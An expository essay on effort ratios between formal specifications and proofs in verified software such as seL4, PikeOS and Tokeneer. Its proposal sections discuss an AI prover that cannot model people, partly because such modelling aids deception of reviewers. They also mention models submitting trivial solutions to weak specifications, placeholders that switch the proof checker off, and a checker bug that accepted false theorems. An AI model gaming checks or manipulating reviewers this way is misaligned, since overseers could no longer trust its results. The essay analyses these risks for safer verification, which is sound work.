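# Human-written specifications and machine-written proofs: effort ratios and the division of labour in verified software

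## A division of labour between people who specify and a machine that proves

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program does what it should. It involves three texts. The code is the set of instructions that a computer runs. The formal specification states precisely, in mathematical terms, what the program must do or must never do. The proof shows, in steps small enough for a computer to check, that the code meets the specification. It covers every input, whereas a test tries the program on only one.

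In several well-known verified systems, the specification took far less work than the proof. This suggests a division of labour in which people who understand what a system is for and who might attack it write the specification, and an AI writes the proof. Because proving is mathematics, the AI could perhaps do it while knowing very little about people.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

Someone might write a one-line specification for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, requiring only that no number in the output come before a smaller one. An ordinary sorting routine meets this requirement, but so does a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, since an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof that this program meets the specification would be easy to write and completely valid.

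The one-line specification lacks a second requirement, that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and this must be worded carefully. Requiring only that the output have the same length as the input would allow a program that returns a row of zeros. Requiring that every number in the input appear in the output, and vice versa, would allow a program that drops duplicates and turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. The specification should require that each number occur exactly as often in the output as in the input.

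Specifications this weak also occur outside textbooks. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code together with a proof. They inspected a random sample of translated specifications by hand and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy, in some cases because the original writers had left out part of what they meant. Models did submit trivial solutions to weak specifications, and these were correct by the terms of the task.

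Proving a sorting routine correct takes more than the two requirements. Suppose the routine works the way many people sort cards, taking the next number and slotting it into place among those already sorted. The proof needs an invariant, a property that holds before and after every step. Here, the invariant is that after k steps the first k numbers are in order and the whole list still holds the same numbers as the input, each as often as before. This is true at the start, when k is 0. Each step preserves it, because slotting a number into its proper place keeps the front of the list in order and loses no numbers. When k reaches the length of the list, the invariant is the same as the specification.

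Someone who only wants to use the routine never has to read that invariant. It belongs to the auxiliary specification, which consists of the invariants, function contracts and intermediate models needed only for the proof. The two requirements, that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input, form the requirement specification. People must read and agree with this part because the final theorem is stated in terms of it. If an invariant is wrong, the proof gets stuck and the prover tries another, but a proof may well succeed with a wrong requirement and so establish a property that nobody wanted.

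The standard large example is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, and a microkernel is one cut down to a few basic services. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code follow its specification. The seL4 project has since added proofs that, in some configurations, one program cannot alter or learn another's data without authorisation.

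The 2009 team proved refinement, which means that every behaviour of a detailed model is one that a more abstract model allows. For example, if the abstract model of a sorting program is "return the same letters, in order of date", two letters with the same date may come out in either order. Code that sorts by date and puts the longer letter first in a tie refines this model, because it always produces a result the model allows. In seL4 the top model is the abstract specification, which describes the effect of each kernel call but not how the kernel achieves it. Below it is an executable specification with all the data structures and algorithms, which the team generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The C code is at the bottom. Klein and colleagues point out that the middle layer is auxiliary, so an error in translating the prototype would not undermine the result,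 because the theorem relates the C code to the abstract specification.

Proving invariants takes up much of the labour in a system like this. If the kernel keeps its queue of waiting threads as a doubly linked list, an invariant might be that every backward link points to the right neighbour and every entry is a thread. The team has to show that no pointer operation anywhere in the kernel can damage the queue, even in code that doesn't handle it. Around 80% of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved concerned preserving invariants.

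Nobody could do this reliably on paper. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL. Like Lean, it is a proof assistant, a program in which people build proofs and the computer checks them. Both contain a lot of code for finding proofs, but trust in a proof depends on a much smaller program, the proof checker, which accepts or rejects the finished proof. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, says such a checker is a few thousand lines long.

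The checker belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proved theorem to be true of the real system. In 2009 seL4's trusted base also included the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware. The seL4 project reports that more than 15 years of use have revealed no functional correctness defects in the verified code. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compiler. The requirement specification is also in the trusted base, and no proof can show that it is correct.

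### A prover that does not model people

A mind-restricted prover is an AI that writes proofs and whose designers keep it from modelling people or other agents in detail. The restriction goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who described a "behaviorist genie" on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. A genie here is an AI that carries out orders. The behaviourist kind may model materials and machines in any depth, but it may model minds only through a short list of approved, simple models. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which did not discuss what goes on inside people's heads.

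In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) called for more practical work on safe AI that does not model humans. Theorem proving is one of their two examples of a complex task that does not depend on humans. They acknowledged that, under this restriction, either a person or another system that does not model humans must turn a useful but vague goal into a well-specified task.

The motive is that an AI with a good model of people is better able to deceive and manipulate them. Its work is also harder to audit, since a result may look right only because the AI has learned what looks right to reviewers.

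The other half of the proposal comes from software engineering and wasn't developed with manipulation particularly in mind. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to take over writing proofs within a few years, with a checker rejecting invalid proofs and the difficulty moving to the specification. Combining this forecast with the restriction on modelling minds gives a fairly definite plan in which people write a specification that accounts for attackers, a mind-restricted prover writes the proof, and a checker accepts or rejects it.

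### The proposal in seven premises

The plan depends on seven claims. They can fail separately, and the damage is different each time.

1. The specification is a small share of the work. The measure here is the effort ratio, the work spent on the specification compared with the work spent on the proof, in person-months or in lines. If a specification takes one month for every ten months of proof, a machine that takes over all the proving cuts the human work to an eleventh. If the ratio is one to one, it only halves it. Kleppmann, who cites 20 person-years of proof for seL4, calls writing the specification "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand". That is plausible for seL4, but one kernel doesn't settle the ratio for other software, and the answer also depends on whether one counts the auxiliary specification.

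2. All knowledge of attackers sits in the specification. An adversary-aware specification is one whose properties and assumptions reflect what an attacker could do or learn. De Moura's example is a library for encrypted connections. An attacker who measures how long the library takes to respond may be able to work out the secret key. A person who knows this writes down that no branch in the code and no memory access may depend on the key. From then on the prover faces a statement about branches and memory, and it needs no idea of who might be holding the stopwatch. The premise is that every relevant fact about attackers can go into the specification in this way, before the proving starts. If some of it only comes up in the middle of a proof, the prover has to think about attackers too, or stop and ask.

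3. Machines can do the proving. By February 2026 there was a striking case. An AI agent running Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training for proofs, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. It had minimal human guidance. As *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* concedes, zlib is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system, so the case leaves open how far the ability extends and how much work remains for people around it. Without this premise the specialists who write proofs today would have to go on writing them.

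4. Proving needs no model of minds. On the face of it this is the safest of the seven, since a theorem about linked lists has no people in it. But somebody chose the theorem and named its parts, and Kumar and Garrabrant themselves warn that even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them. Nor does the zlib result count as evidence here. Claude learned from human writing, which is the sort of training that Kumar and Garrabrant expect to produce models of humans, so it shows what an unrestricted prover can do. If good proving turns out to require an understanding of people, the restriction costs capability, perhaps a lot of it.

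5. A proof checker makes the prover's honesty irrelevant. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a manifesto for controlling advanced AI by proof, rests on this point: however intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood, and checking a proof is cheap. The premise is close to true, with two conditions attached. One is that the checker itself works, and checkers have bugs; the developers of Lean (2026) fixed one in July that let a malicious program obtain acceptance for any theorem at all, including false ones. The other is that the prover has proved the theorem it was given. Bursuc and colleagues screened their models' answers for placeholders that switch the checker off, and barred the models from rewriting a requirement into one that is trivially true. Both problems look like ordinary engineering. They do mean that "the checker accepted it" is a slightly weaker statement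 than it sounds.

6. Little has to pass back from the prover to people. In the ideal case people learn a single bit, accepted or not accepted, and a single bit leaves hardly any room for manipulation. Practice is messier. De Moura counts it among the benefits of proving that the AI may discover that the specification needs revision. Then somebody has to hear about it, presumably with an explanation, and an explanation from the prover is just the kind of output that the restriction on modelling minds was supposed to make unnecessary. The zlib theorem has a mild example in it. It covers only inputs smaller than 2^30 bytes, about a gigabyte, because the AI picked a limit that let it finish the proof. The limit is probably harmless, but a person still has to notice it and decide whether it matters.

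7. People can get the specification right. Everything else depends on this one, because a checker will accept a proof of the wrong theorem as readily as a proof of the right one. The sorting routine is the toy version. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI models turn problem descriptions into formal specifications, has a case only a little less simple: the requirement was that two numbers share no common factor, and the model's version merely ruled out that both were even, so 3 and 6 passed. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions in their own benchmark, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak. Many of those specifications came from automatic translation, so the figure is no measure of what careful people would write. But careful people can miss things too, and a theorem can look complete when it isn't. Taken alone, the zlib theorem would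 also hold for a compressor that leaves its input untouched, paired with a decompressor that does the same. What rules that out is the library's ordinary test suite, which the Lean version passed before the proving began. The seL4 developers likewise still run tests on code they have already proved correct, partly to find out whether the specification describes the kernel they meant to build.

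## How effort was split between specification and proof in seL4

The belief that specifications take little effort and proofs take a lot is based in large part on seL4, because Klein and colleagues recorded how long each part took. The abstract specification took about four person-months and the proofs specific to the kernel took eleven person-years, a ratio of 1:33. The same records also give ratios of 1:60 and 1:4, depending on which work one counts as specification and which as proof.

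### Three descriptions of one kernel

The scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run, shows how the layers differ. The abstract specification defines it in about four lines, which collect all the threads that are ready to run and switch either to any one of them or to the idle thread. They don't specify which thread should go first.

The executable specification defines how the scheduler chooses the next thread. The scheduler keeps a queue of threads for each priority level and searches the queues from the highest priority down, removing any thread it finds that isn't ready. Threads of equal priority take turns. The C code implements the same scheme with arrays, pointers and tightly packed records. Programmers wrote the C code by hand because automatic translation from the Haskell prototype would have removed most of their opportunities to make it fast. Writing it took about two person-months.

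Two proofs connect these layers. The design proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and the code proof shows that the C code refines the executable specification. Together they show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

Both proofs work by forward simulation, which compares two models one step at a time. Let R be a relation that pairs each state s of the detailed model with the abstract states σ that describe the same situation. Suppose R holds between s and σ, and the detailed model can step from s to s′. The team then has to show that the abstract model can step from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. If the abstract model can match every step this way, it can match every run.

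For the scheduler, R pairs a state that has queues with a state that has the same threads but no queues. Suppose the detailed scheduler finds thread 7 ready at the head of the top queue and switches to it. The abstract scheduler may pick any ready thread, so it can pick thread 7 too, and the two states still agree. This requires the entry at the head of the queue to be a real thread, which is guaranteed not by the scheduler's own code but by an invariant that the whole kernel has to maintain.

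### Several ratios from one set of records

The abstract specification is 4,900 lines of Isabelle/HOL, and the executable specification is 13,000. The design proof took 110,000 lines and about eight person-years, and the code proof took 55,000 lines and just under three person-years. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, attribute another nine person-years to general tools: a formal model of the C language, proof automation and libraries. Including libraries and machine-generated proofs, the total in 2009 was 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says on its *Proof Statistics* page that this would fill about 3,500 printed pages.

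| Counted as specification | Counted as proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification, 4 person-months | Design and code proofs, 11 person-years | 1:33 |
| Abstract specification, 4 person-months | Both proofs plus tools, 20 person-years | 1:60 |
| Abstract specification, 4,900 lines | Design and code proofs, 165,000 lines | 1:34 |
| Abstract specification, 4,900 lines | Both proofs plus libraries and generated proofs, 200,000 lines | 1:41 |
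| Abstract specification plus set-up of the executable one, 7 person-months | Design and code proofs, 11 person-years | 1:19 |
| Both of these plus the Haskell prototype, 31 person-months | Design and code proofs, 11 person-years | 1:4 |

The 1:33 ratio of specification to proof effort counts only the work on this kernel's proof, while the 1:60 ratio also includes building the tools. Neither ratio is a good forecast for the next kernel, because the team expected a similar project using the same methods to need about six person-years of proof. That would make the ratio 1:18 if the specification again took four months.

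Counting lines measures how much text people have to write, check and keep up to date. It gives nearly the same split between specification and proof as counting months of work, because both were written at roughly 1,200 lines a month. The similar rates are probably not a coincidence. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, later compared effort with final size across several seL4 proofs and specifications and found a strong linear relation. The proofs seem to have taken more work because they had far more lines, with each line taking about as much effort as a line of specification.

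Line counts also give an idea of how much people must read and agree with. The abstract specification is 4,900 lines, about a third as long as the C code, which fills 15,000 lines once a tool has translated it into Isabelle's language. The specification's concepts are also simpler, with sets and trees in place of pointers, but it is still a lot of logic to agree with.

The last row of the table makes the biggest difference. The Haskell prototype took about two person-years, including design, documentation and testing. A tool then translated it into the executable specification, and the three person-months recorded for that layer cover only setting up the tool. If "specification" means all the thinking that came before the proof, it includes the prototype. There is a decent case for this definition, because an early version of the prototype came before the abstract specification, whose writers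 could draw on colleagues who had already worked out much of how the kernel would work. Without that earlier work, the abstract specification might have taken more than four months.

One can argue that the two years of design work belong on neither side of the ratio, because any new kernel needs a design and this was ordinary development. By a standard formula for software costs, a kernel of this size should have taken four person-years to develop. The team spent 2.2, including the Haskell prototype, and concluded that the prototype had saved them money even without counting its benefits for the proof.

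The whole seL4 project, including development, specifications, tools and proofs, took 22.7 person-years. If an AI had supplied the tools and both proofs, people would still have had to design the kernel and write the C code and specifications. That work took about 2.7 person-years, or an eighth of the total, and most of it was design. The saving would have been large, but much smaller than the factor of 33 or 60 suggested by the ratios of proof effort to specification effort.

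All of these figures are less precise than they look. The 2014 paper marks which efforts the team counted week by week and which are rough, conservative estimates, and the four months for the abstract specification is an estimate. Because that number is so small, a modest error changes the ratio a lot. If the true figure were six months, the ratio would be 1:22 instead of 1:33. The estimate may also leave out some later work, since the design proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and the records don't show which task the team booked that time to.

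### Why invariants took most of the first proof

Within the design proof, establishing invariants took 80% of the effort, or about 6.4 person-years. Matching the steps of the two models took the remaining 20%, or about 1.6 person-years. The team proved more than 150 invariants of four kinds.

The simplest invariants concern low-level memory, such as the requirement that no two kernel objects overlap. Typing invariants require every reference to lead to an object of the right type. Many of them concern capabilities, the tokens that allow a program in seL4 to use a particular object in a particular way. For example, if a capability refers to a thread, the memory it points to must hold a thread's record, not a page table or leftover data. A programming language stricter than C would have guaranteed some of these properties automatically.

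Data structure invariants cover the shape of lists and trees, for instance that a list contains no loops. They are easy to state but harder to prove, because ordinary code temporarily breaks them whenever it inserts or removes an item, and the proof has to account for each violation until the code restores the invariant.

The fourth kind, algorithmic invariants, is specific to how seL4 works and took most of the effort. A simple example is that whenever a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply. This links a capability in one part of memory to the state of an object in another.

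Reusing a block of memory is a harder case. The kernel must first establish that nothing in the system still refers to anything inside the block. Searching all of memory would be far too slow, so the kernel only checks whether the block's capability has any children in a tree that records which capability came from which. If it has none, the kernel reuses the block.

Several invariants together show that the kernel can safely reuse a block of memory when the block's capability has no children in the capability tree. Every live object, meaning one that holds references to other objects, has some capability pointing to it, and any capability to something inside a block descends from the block's capability. If a live object remained in the block, the capability pointing to it would have to descend from a capability that has no children. This is impossible, so the block contains no live objects.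 References in seL4 also come in pairs: if x refers to y, then y holds a reference that leads back to x. An object that holds no references therefore has nothing pointing at it, and the kernel can safely reuse its memory.

The code for this check is a single pointer comparison. The proof depends on all of these invariants, and every operation in the kernel must preserve each of them, including the one about the queue. This is the main reason for the 80%. An invariant takes little effort to write down, but the work of proving it grows with the size of the whole kernel, and many of the 150 depend on one another.

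When the developers made small local optimisations to the kernel, changes that took a day to write took one person two or three days to verify. The team later added reply capabilities, which the kernel creates when a message arrives and deletes after one use. This changed less than 5% of the code but broke a number of existing invariants about how capabilities are created and deleted. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

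In the late 1970s, a team at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of the Unix operating system. In five person-years it finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs. Like the seL4 team, it concluded that invariants dominated the work.

Invariants also explain why the code proof took so much less effort. About 90% of them were in place by the end of the design proof, and the team arranged the code proof so that it needed no new invariants about the C code itself.

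The effort ratio depends a good deal on who finds the invariants, which are auxiliary specification. The figure of 1:33 counts them as part of the proof, which is fair if the prover can find them. If people have to supply them, some of the 6.4 person-years moves to the human side. The records don't separate the time spent finding invariants from the time spent proving them, so they give only an upper limit on the amount to move. If all 6.4 person-years counted as specification, the ratio would reverse to about three parts specification to two parts proof. The true share was surely much smaller, as most of that time must have gone on proving. Still, Klein and colleagues remarked in 2017 that even fully automatic provers needed significant help from their users, and gave invariants as their first example.

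### Access rights and the fast path

Later work on the same kernel produced a very different ratio. The capability distribution language, or capDL, describes a system purely by which objects exist and which capabilities each holds. An engineer can use it to specify who may access what when a machine starts up. To connect such descriptions to the real kernel, the team wrote a second, more abstract model of seL4 that describes how each kernel call changes access rights but omits details such as memory contents. They then proved that the kernel's abstract specification refines this model.

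Klein and colleagues counted this effort week by week. The model took 7.2 person-months and the proof took 17.2, a ratio of 1:2.4. If a machine had done the proving, the human work would have fallen to a little under a third of the total.

Part of the difference comes from the proof. Like the later security proofs, it dealt only with the abstract specification, not the C code. It could presumably also reuse invariants that the team had already proved. And a model that omits so much allows more outcomes, which makes it easier to match. But the capDL model also took nearly twice as long to write as the abstract specification, although it describes less of what the kernel does. Perhaps access rights are awkward to model, since capDL has to turn permissions that seL4 keeps implicitly, for example in its memory tables, into explicit capabilities. Or perhaps careful timekeeping gives higher numbers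 than an estimate does. If the abstract specification had also taken 7.2 months, the ratio for the original proof would be 1:18.

The fast path, by contrast, needed no new abstract specification. It is a hand-tuned shortcut, 287 lines of C, for the most common kind of message between programs, and it only had to do what the ordinary route does. One experienced engineer spent about five person-months on the verification, which came to 5,913 lines. Stating the requirement took almost no effort, so a ratio of proof effort to specification effort would be close to meaningless. Optimisations may well suit the proposed division of labour best, because the old code already defines what the new code should do.

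### Specifications and proofs today

The seL4 proofs have grown about fivefold since 2009. Proof and specification together reached some 480,000 lines by 2014 and more than 600,000 by 2017. In *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, Gernot Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, puts the total at well over a million. The kernel has hardly grown, and Heiser gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

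Most of the growth comes from proving more things about much the same code. Different processors need their own versions of the proofs, and the project now covers Arm, RISC-V and Intel chips. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced that the company Proofcraft had added a proof for 64-bit Arm that programs cannot learn one another's data without authorisation. In July 2026, the version 16 release notes (seL4, 2026) reported a functional correctness proof on 64-bit RISC-V for a kernel variant that guarantees processor time to critical tasks. The equivalent proof for 64-bit Arm was still under way.

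These totals combine specifications and proofs, but the size of the specification can be roughly estimated. Klein and colleagues found in 2017 that the length of each kernel call's specification rises in proportion to the length of its C code. If the proportions of 2009 still hold, the abstract specification for one type of processor should now be around 6,000 lines. Comparing that with the million lines of proof would not give a useful ratio, because the million lines cover several processors and many theorems besides functional correctness.

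The same 2017 paper compared the size of individual statements, measured by how many distinct definitions each one involves, with the length of their proofs. Within each of six projects, four of them parts of seL4, proof length rose roughly with the square of statement size. If the same held for whole systems, a specification twice as long would need four times as much proof, and a specification-to-proof ratio of 1:34 would become 1:68.

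The evidence for that last step is limited. The relation is much weaker if one counts definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses, and the steepness of the curve varied widely between projects. A broader study of about 200 Isabelle developments found a good fit in only about 50, though proofs about software were prominent among those. Heiser nevertheless treats the square law as a working rule and concludes that splitting a system into ten equal modules could, at best, cut the proof effort to a tenth. seL4 itself is hard to split this way because its functions depend so heavily on one another. Software that is easier to split should need less proof effort relative to specification effort.

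## Effort ratios in other verified systems and why they differ

Comparisons between verified systems usually count lines of text instead of months of work. Lines are a fair substitute because the seL4 proofs took effort in proportion to their length, and Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found the same for individual engineers. Most systems, like seL4, have much more proof than specification, but the ratio of specification to proof varies from 1:5 to 1:68, and on two well-documented projects the specification took more work than the proof.

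### Line counts from other systems

Gernot Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) collects figures for several verified kernels and similar software. Papers often compare such systems by lines of proof per line of code, which Heiser considers close to meaningless. The same sorting routine, for example, is easier to verify against a weak specification than against a full one. The size of the specification matters more, so Heiser included it in the figures.

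People wrote the proofs for CertiKOS and SeKVM by hand in Coq, a proof assistant like Isabelle. CertiKOS is an operating system kernel, and SeKVM is a hypervisor, which lets several virtual machines share one computer. The developers of Ironclad and of two Rust systems that Heiser doesn't name used Dafny and Verus, which pass most of the proving to an automatic solver. Heiser received some of the numbers privately, and the teams may have separated specification from proof differently.

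CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, is harder to compare with other systems. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) puts the original development at about 35,000 lines of Coq, of which 13% is the compiler and 87% is specification and proof combined. Proving that a compiled program behaves as its source program does requires a specification of what C programs and machine instructions mean. That specification is long, although other projects have since reused CompCert's definition of C.

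The Nitro Isolation Engine, a recent industrial case, keeps customers' virtual machines apart on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a proof about hypercalls, the requests that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The specification states what must be true before and after each hypercall. AWS also proved that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data. The proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly.

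The 2025 announcement *Nitro Isolation Engine* gives around 260,000 lines for models and proofs together, and slides from AWS (2026) give 330,000 lines of proof. According to Amazon's article *Isabelle/HOL*, the proof rests on specifications of the processor, the hypercalls' Rust code and correct behaviour, and the security properties, which take up "much of" a quarter of a million lines. If "much" means a third, the ratio of specification to proof is only 1:2.

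| System | Counted as specification | Specification (lines) | Proof (lines) | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS | Expected behaviour | 1,400 | 95,000 | 1:68 | Heiser |
| SeKVM | Expected behaviour | 1,700 | 24,000 | 1:14 | Heiser |
| Ironclad | Expected behaviour | 3,500 | 33,000 | 1:9.5 | Heiser |
| Smaller Rust system | Expected behaviour | 600 | 5,000 | 1:8 | Heiser |
| Larger Rust system | Expected behaviour | 2,300 | 11,000 | 1:5 | Heiser |
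| CompCert | All specifications | About 30,000 with proof | Included at left | Unknown | Ringer and colleagues |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Processor, Rust code, hypercall behaviour, security properties | About 260,000 with proof | Included at left | Unknown, perhaps near 1:2 | *Nitro Isolation Engine*; *Isabelle/HOL* |

Part of the variation in these ratios comes from specification size. If proof length grows with the square of specification length, a longer specification will need more proof per line even when the team is just as efficient. Dividing each proof's length by the square of its specification's length corrects for this. At seL4's rate, a 1,000-line specification would need about 6,900 lines of proof. At SeKVM's rate it would need 8,300, so the two systems are much closer than their raw ratios of 1:34 and 1:14. At CertiKOS's rate it would need 48,000, a difference the square law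 doesn't explain.

The same calculation gives 2,700 lines for Ironclad and 2,100 for the larger Rust system, so automatic solvers seem to have cut the written proof to between a quarter and two fifths of what it would otherwise be. The smaller Rust system is an exception, at 13,900 lines. Heiser suspects that other work, which doesn't grow with the square, still dominates in a system this small. These findings are tentative because they rest on only six systems.

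Heiser also doubted that anyone would soon verify something as complex as seL4 with an automatic solver. Later that year Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used Verus to prove that Atmosphere, a microkernel with about 6,000 lines of executable code, refines a high-level specification. Like seL4, Atmosphere controls access through capabilities. Whether it is as complex is debatable, and Heiser thinks supposedly similar kernels usually simplify something important.

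Published standards already define what many cryptographic algorithms should do, so the people verifying a cryptographic library mostly have to translate, an advantage that line counts don't capture. In Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, the developers convert the standard's algorithm into a formal specification and prove that a model of the Rust code agrees with it.

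### Projects where specification was the larger job

Baumann, Beckert and colleagues verified core parts of PikeOS, a commercial microkernel used in aircraft and elsewhere. In *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012), they concluded that, with modern tools, the bottleneck in verifying large software was specification. This seems to contradict the seL4 record.

The verification tool VCC reads C code annotated with logical statements that an ordinary compiler ignores. For a function that returns the smallest number in an array, the annotations require the array to have at least one element, and state that the result is in the array and that no element is smaller. VCC turns the code and annotations into formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver fails, people change the annotations and run it again, rather than writing a proof themselves as the seL4 team did.

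Part of the PikeOS memory manager had five lines of annotation for every line of code. Another group in the same research programme used VCC on Microsoft's hypervisor Hyper-V, which has about 100,000 lines of code, and reported at most three lines of annotation per line of code.

VCC needs so many annotations because it checks each function separately. When one function calls another, VCC ignores the called function's code and relies on its contract, the annotations that specify what the function requires and guarantees. Even a tiny helper therefore needs a contract. The contract also has to be about the right strength, because stronger guarantees make the callers easier to verify but the function itself harder.

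Many small functions in PikeOS work on the same large data structures, so changing one contract often meant changing others. Some annotations were needed only to help the solver. For example, VCC needed an extra hint to verify that there is an integer equal to 1.

The PikeOS team also had to verify existing code as it was, whereas the seL4 team wrote a new kernel with verification in mind. The PikeOS team verified only part of its kernel, several thousand lines including annotations. The complaint about specification isn't unique to this project. *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017), a survey of formal work on kernels that isolate programs from one another, lists the specification bottleneck among four open challenges.

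The Tokeneer ID Station has an even more striking effort ratio, measured in hours. The US National Security Agency commissioned it to find out whether rigorous methods could produce secure software at a reasonable cost. The station checks a person's fingerprint and security token before it unlocks the door to a protected area. Altran Praxis wrote a specification in Z, a notation based on sets and logic, and then a program in SPARK, a version of the language Ada. Writing the specification and arguing informally for its security properties took 233.5 hours.

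In *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification*, Cristiá and Rossi (2020) translated Tokeneer's Z specification into {log}, a language in which a program is also a logical formula. The {log} solver discharged 523 proof obligations in about 14 minutes. They estimate that the translation and proofs together took between 40 and 120 hours of human work. On these numbers, specification took between two and six times as long as proof.

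The theorem behind those numbers is much weaker than seL4's. Of the 523 obligations, 325 concern invariants. One is that the door is locked exactly when the clock has reached the time set for locking it again. In the original Z specification this was true by definition, because a Z author can make an invariant part of the definition of a state, and then no operation can lead to a state that violates it. Cristiá and Rossi removed the invariants from the definition, added the conditions that some operations then needed, and proved that every operation preserves the invariants.

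Another 93 obligations check that formulas were negated correctly, which matters because {log} proves a statement by showing that its negation cannot be true. Others confirm that the starting state satisfies the invariants and that each operation can occur.

Altran Praxis had listed six security properties and formalised five. The {log} solver proved four of these, but could not do the reasoning about integer intervals that the fifth required. The most important property governs when the door may unlock. Z could not express it fully, because it depends on the whole sequence of events leading to the unlocking. Cristiá and Rossi came closer to the intended meaning with 16 obligations. Eleven show that the system can move between states only in certain ways, four establish facts that hold at some of those states, and the last proves the unlocking property.

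All these results are about the {log} prototype. Cristiá and Rossi left the SPARK program to future work, so their 40 to 120 hours don't include the kind of work that took the seL4 team 11 person-years, connecting the specification to C code. The estimate is also rough and comes from people who know {log} very well. Still, Tokeneer shows that proving properties of a specification can take less human time than writing it when a solver can handle the logic involved.

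### Which specifications need a human author

The ratios for seL4 (1:34 by lines) and PikeOS (5:1) differ largely because the seL4 figure counts invariants as proof, while the PikeOS figure counts invariants and contracts as specification. People had to find the invariants in both projects.

Baumann and colleagues drew a useful distinction between requirement and auxiliary specifications, and criticised VCC for giving both the same syntax. They wanted requirements in a separate file or marked with a keyword, so that anyone certifying the software could see what had been verified. When the software changes, engineers may rewrite or delete auxiliary annotations as they like, but they have to keep the requirements.

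The same contract can be a requirement or auxiliary, depending on how the function is used. If a library offers the smallest-number function to the public, its contract is a requirement, because users will rely on it. If the function is a helper inside a kernel, its contract is auxiliary, because somebody could replace the contract or remove the function without changing the kernel's guarantees.

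The post *seL4 kernel is formally verified* separately counts the lines of specification and lemmas for a small example, a model of how a processor looks up memory addresses. A reader has to agree with about 100 lines of specification, plus a few results, such as that reading one address doesn't affect the data returned by reading another. The auxiliary lemmas take about 1,500 lines, not counting the commands that prove them. A reader who trusts the proof assistant can skip these lemmas.

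A person has to take responsibility for the requirements because they record what people want. The PikeOS manual describes a call that changes a thread's priority and returns the old one. But another thread may interrupt the call and change the priority before it returns, and the manual doesn't specify whether the call should then return the priority from before it began or the one the other thread set. A prover could verify the code against either requirement, so somebody who knows what the call is for has to choose.

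The auxiliary specification doesn't need a human author in the same way. A machine can guess at invariants and helper contracts, because a bad guess makes a proof fail and wastes only time. However, Baumann and colleagues found that people who had built the system were vital for choosing good abstractions, since it was often unclear from the code alone which properties of a data structure mattered. That suggests a machine would do better with design documents as well as code, but not that a person has to check its output.

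An annotation that looks auxiliary can do damage in one place, on a function that outside programs call. If the prover adds a condition such as "the array has at least one element" to an internal function, VCC checks that every caller meets it. But nobody checks the outside programs, so adding the same condition to a function they call makes the theorem cover fewer cases. The size limit in the zlib proof is an example. People have to set the conditions at the outer boundary before the prover starts, or at least review any change to them.

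For the Nitro Isolation Engine, which parts of the specification count as requirements depends on the claim a customer cares about. A customer who only wants to know that virtual machines are isolated from each other has to agree with the security properties and trust the models of the processor and the Rust code. For that customer, the detailed specification of each hypercall is auxiliary. It becomes a requirement for customers who also care about AWS's claim that the hypercalls behave correctly.

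### Doubling a statement and splitting it

The square law comes from Matichuk, Murray and colleagues' *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015). They analysed 15,018 lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof, from six Isabelle projects with about 215,000 lines of proof. Matichuk's *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018) explains the method in more detail.

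The study measured the size of a statement by counting the definitions needed to write it, including the definitions behind those definitions, all the way down. Each definition counts once, however often it appears. Suppose A has a size of 100, B has a size of 200, and they share no definitions. If C means "not A or not B", its size is 303, which is 300 for A and B, one each for "not" and "or", and one for C itself. The size of a lemma's proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove that lemma and every other lemma it relies on within the same project.

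This raw count can be misleading. The statement "C or not C" has a size of at least 300, although it is true whatever C means. The team therefore also estimated an idealised size, which leaves out definitions that the proof never uses and is 2 for "C or not C". The correction made a large difference in the project on information flow in seL4, where a cluster of quite general lemmas mentioned the entire abstract specification. A quadratic curve explained 15% of the variation in proof length there with raw sizes and 73% with idealised sizes. Across the six projects, the figure for idealised sizes ranged from 69% to 94%.

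The best fit was for the proof of invariants about seL4's abstract specification. If x is the idealised size of a statement, the predicted number of lines of proof is

0.04325x² − 4.399x + 100.4.

A statement of size 400 should need about 5,300 lines and a statement of size 800 about 24,300, which is 4.6 times as many. If an engineer can split the larger statement into two unrelated statements of size 400, the two together should need about 10,500 lines, or 57% fewer.

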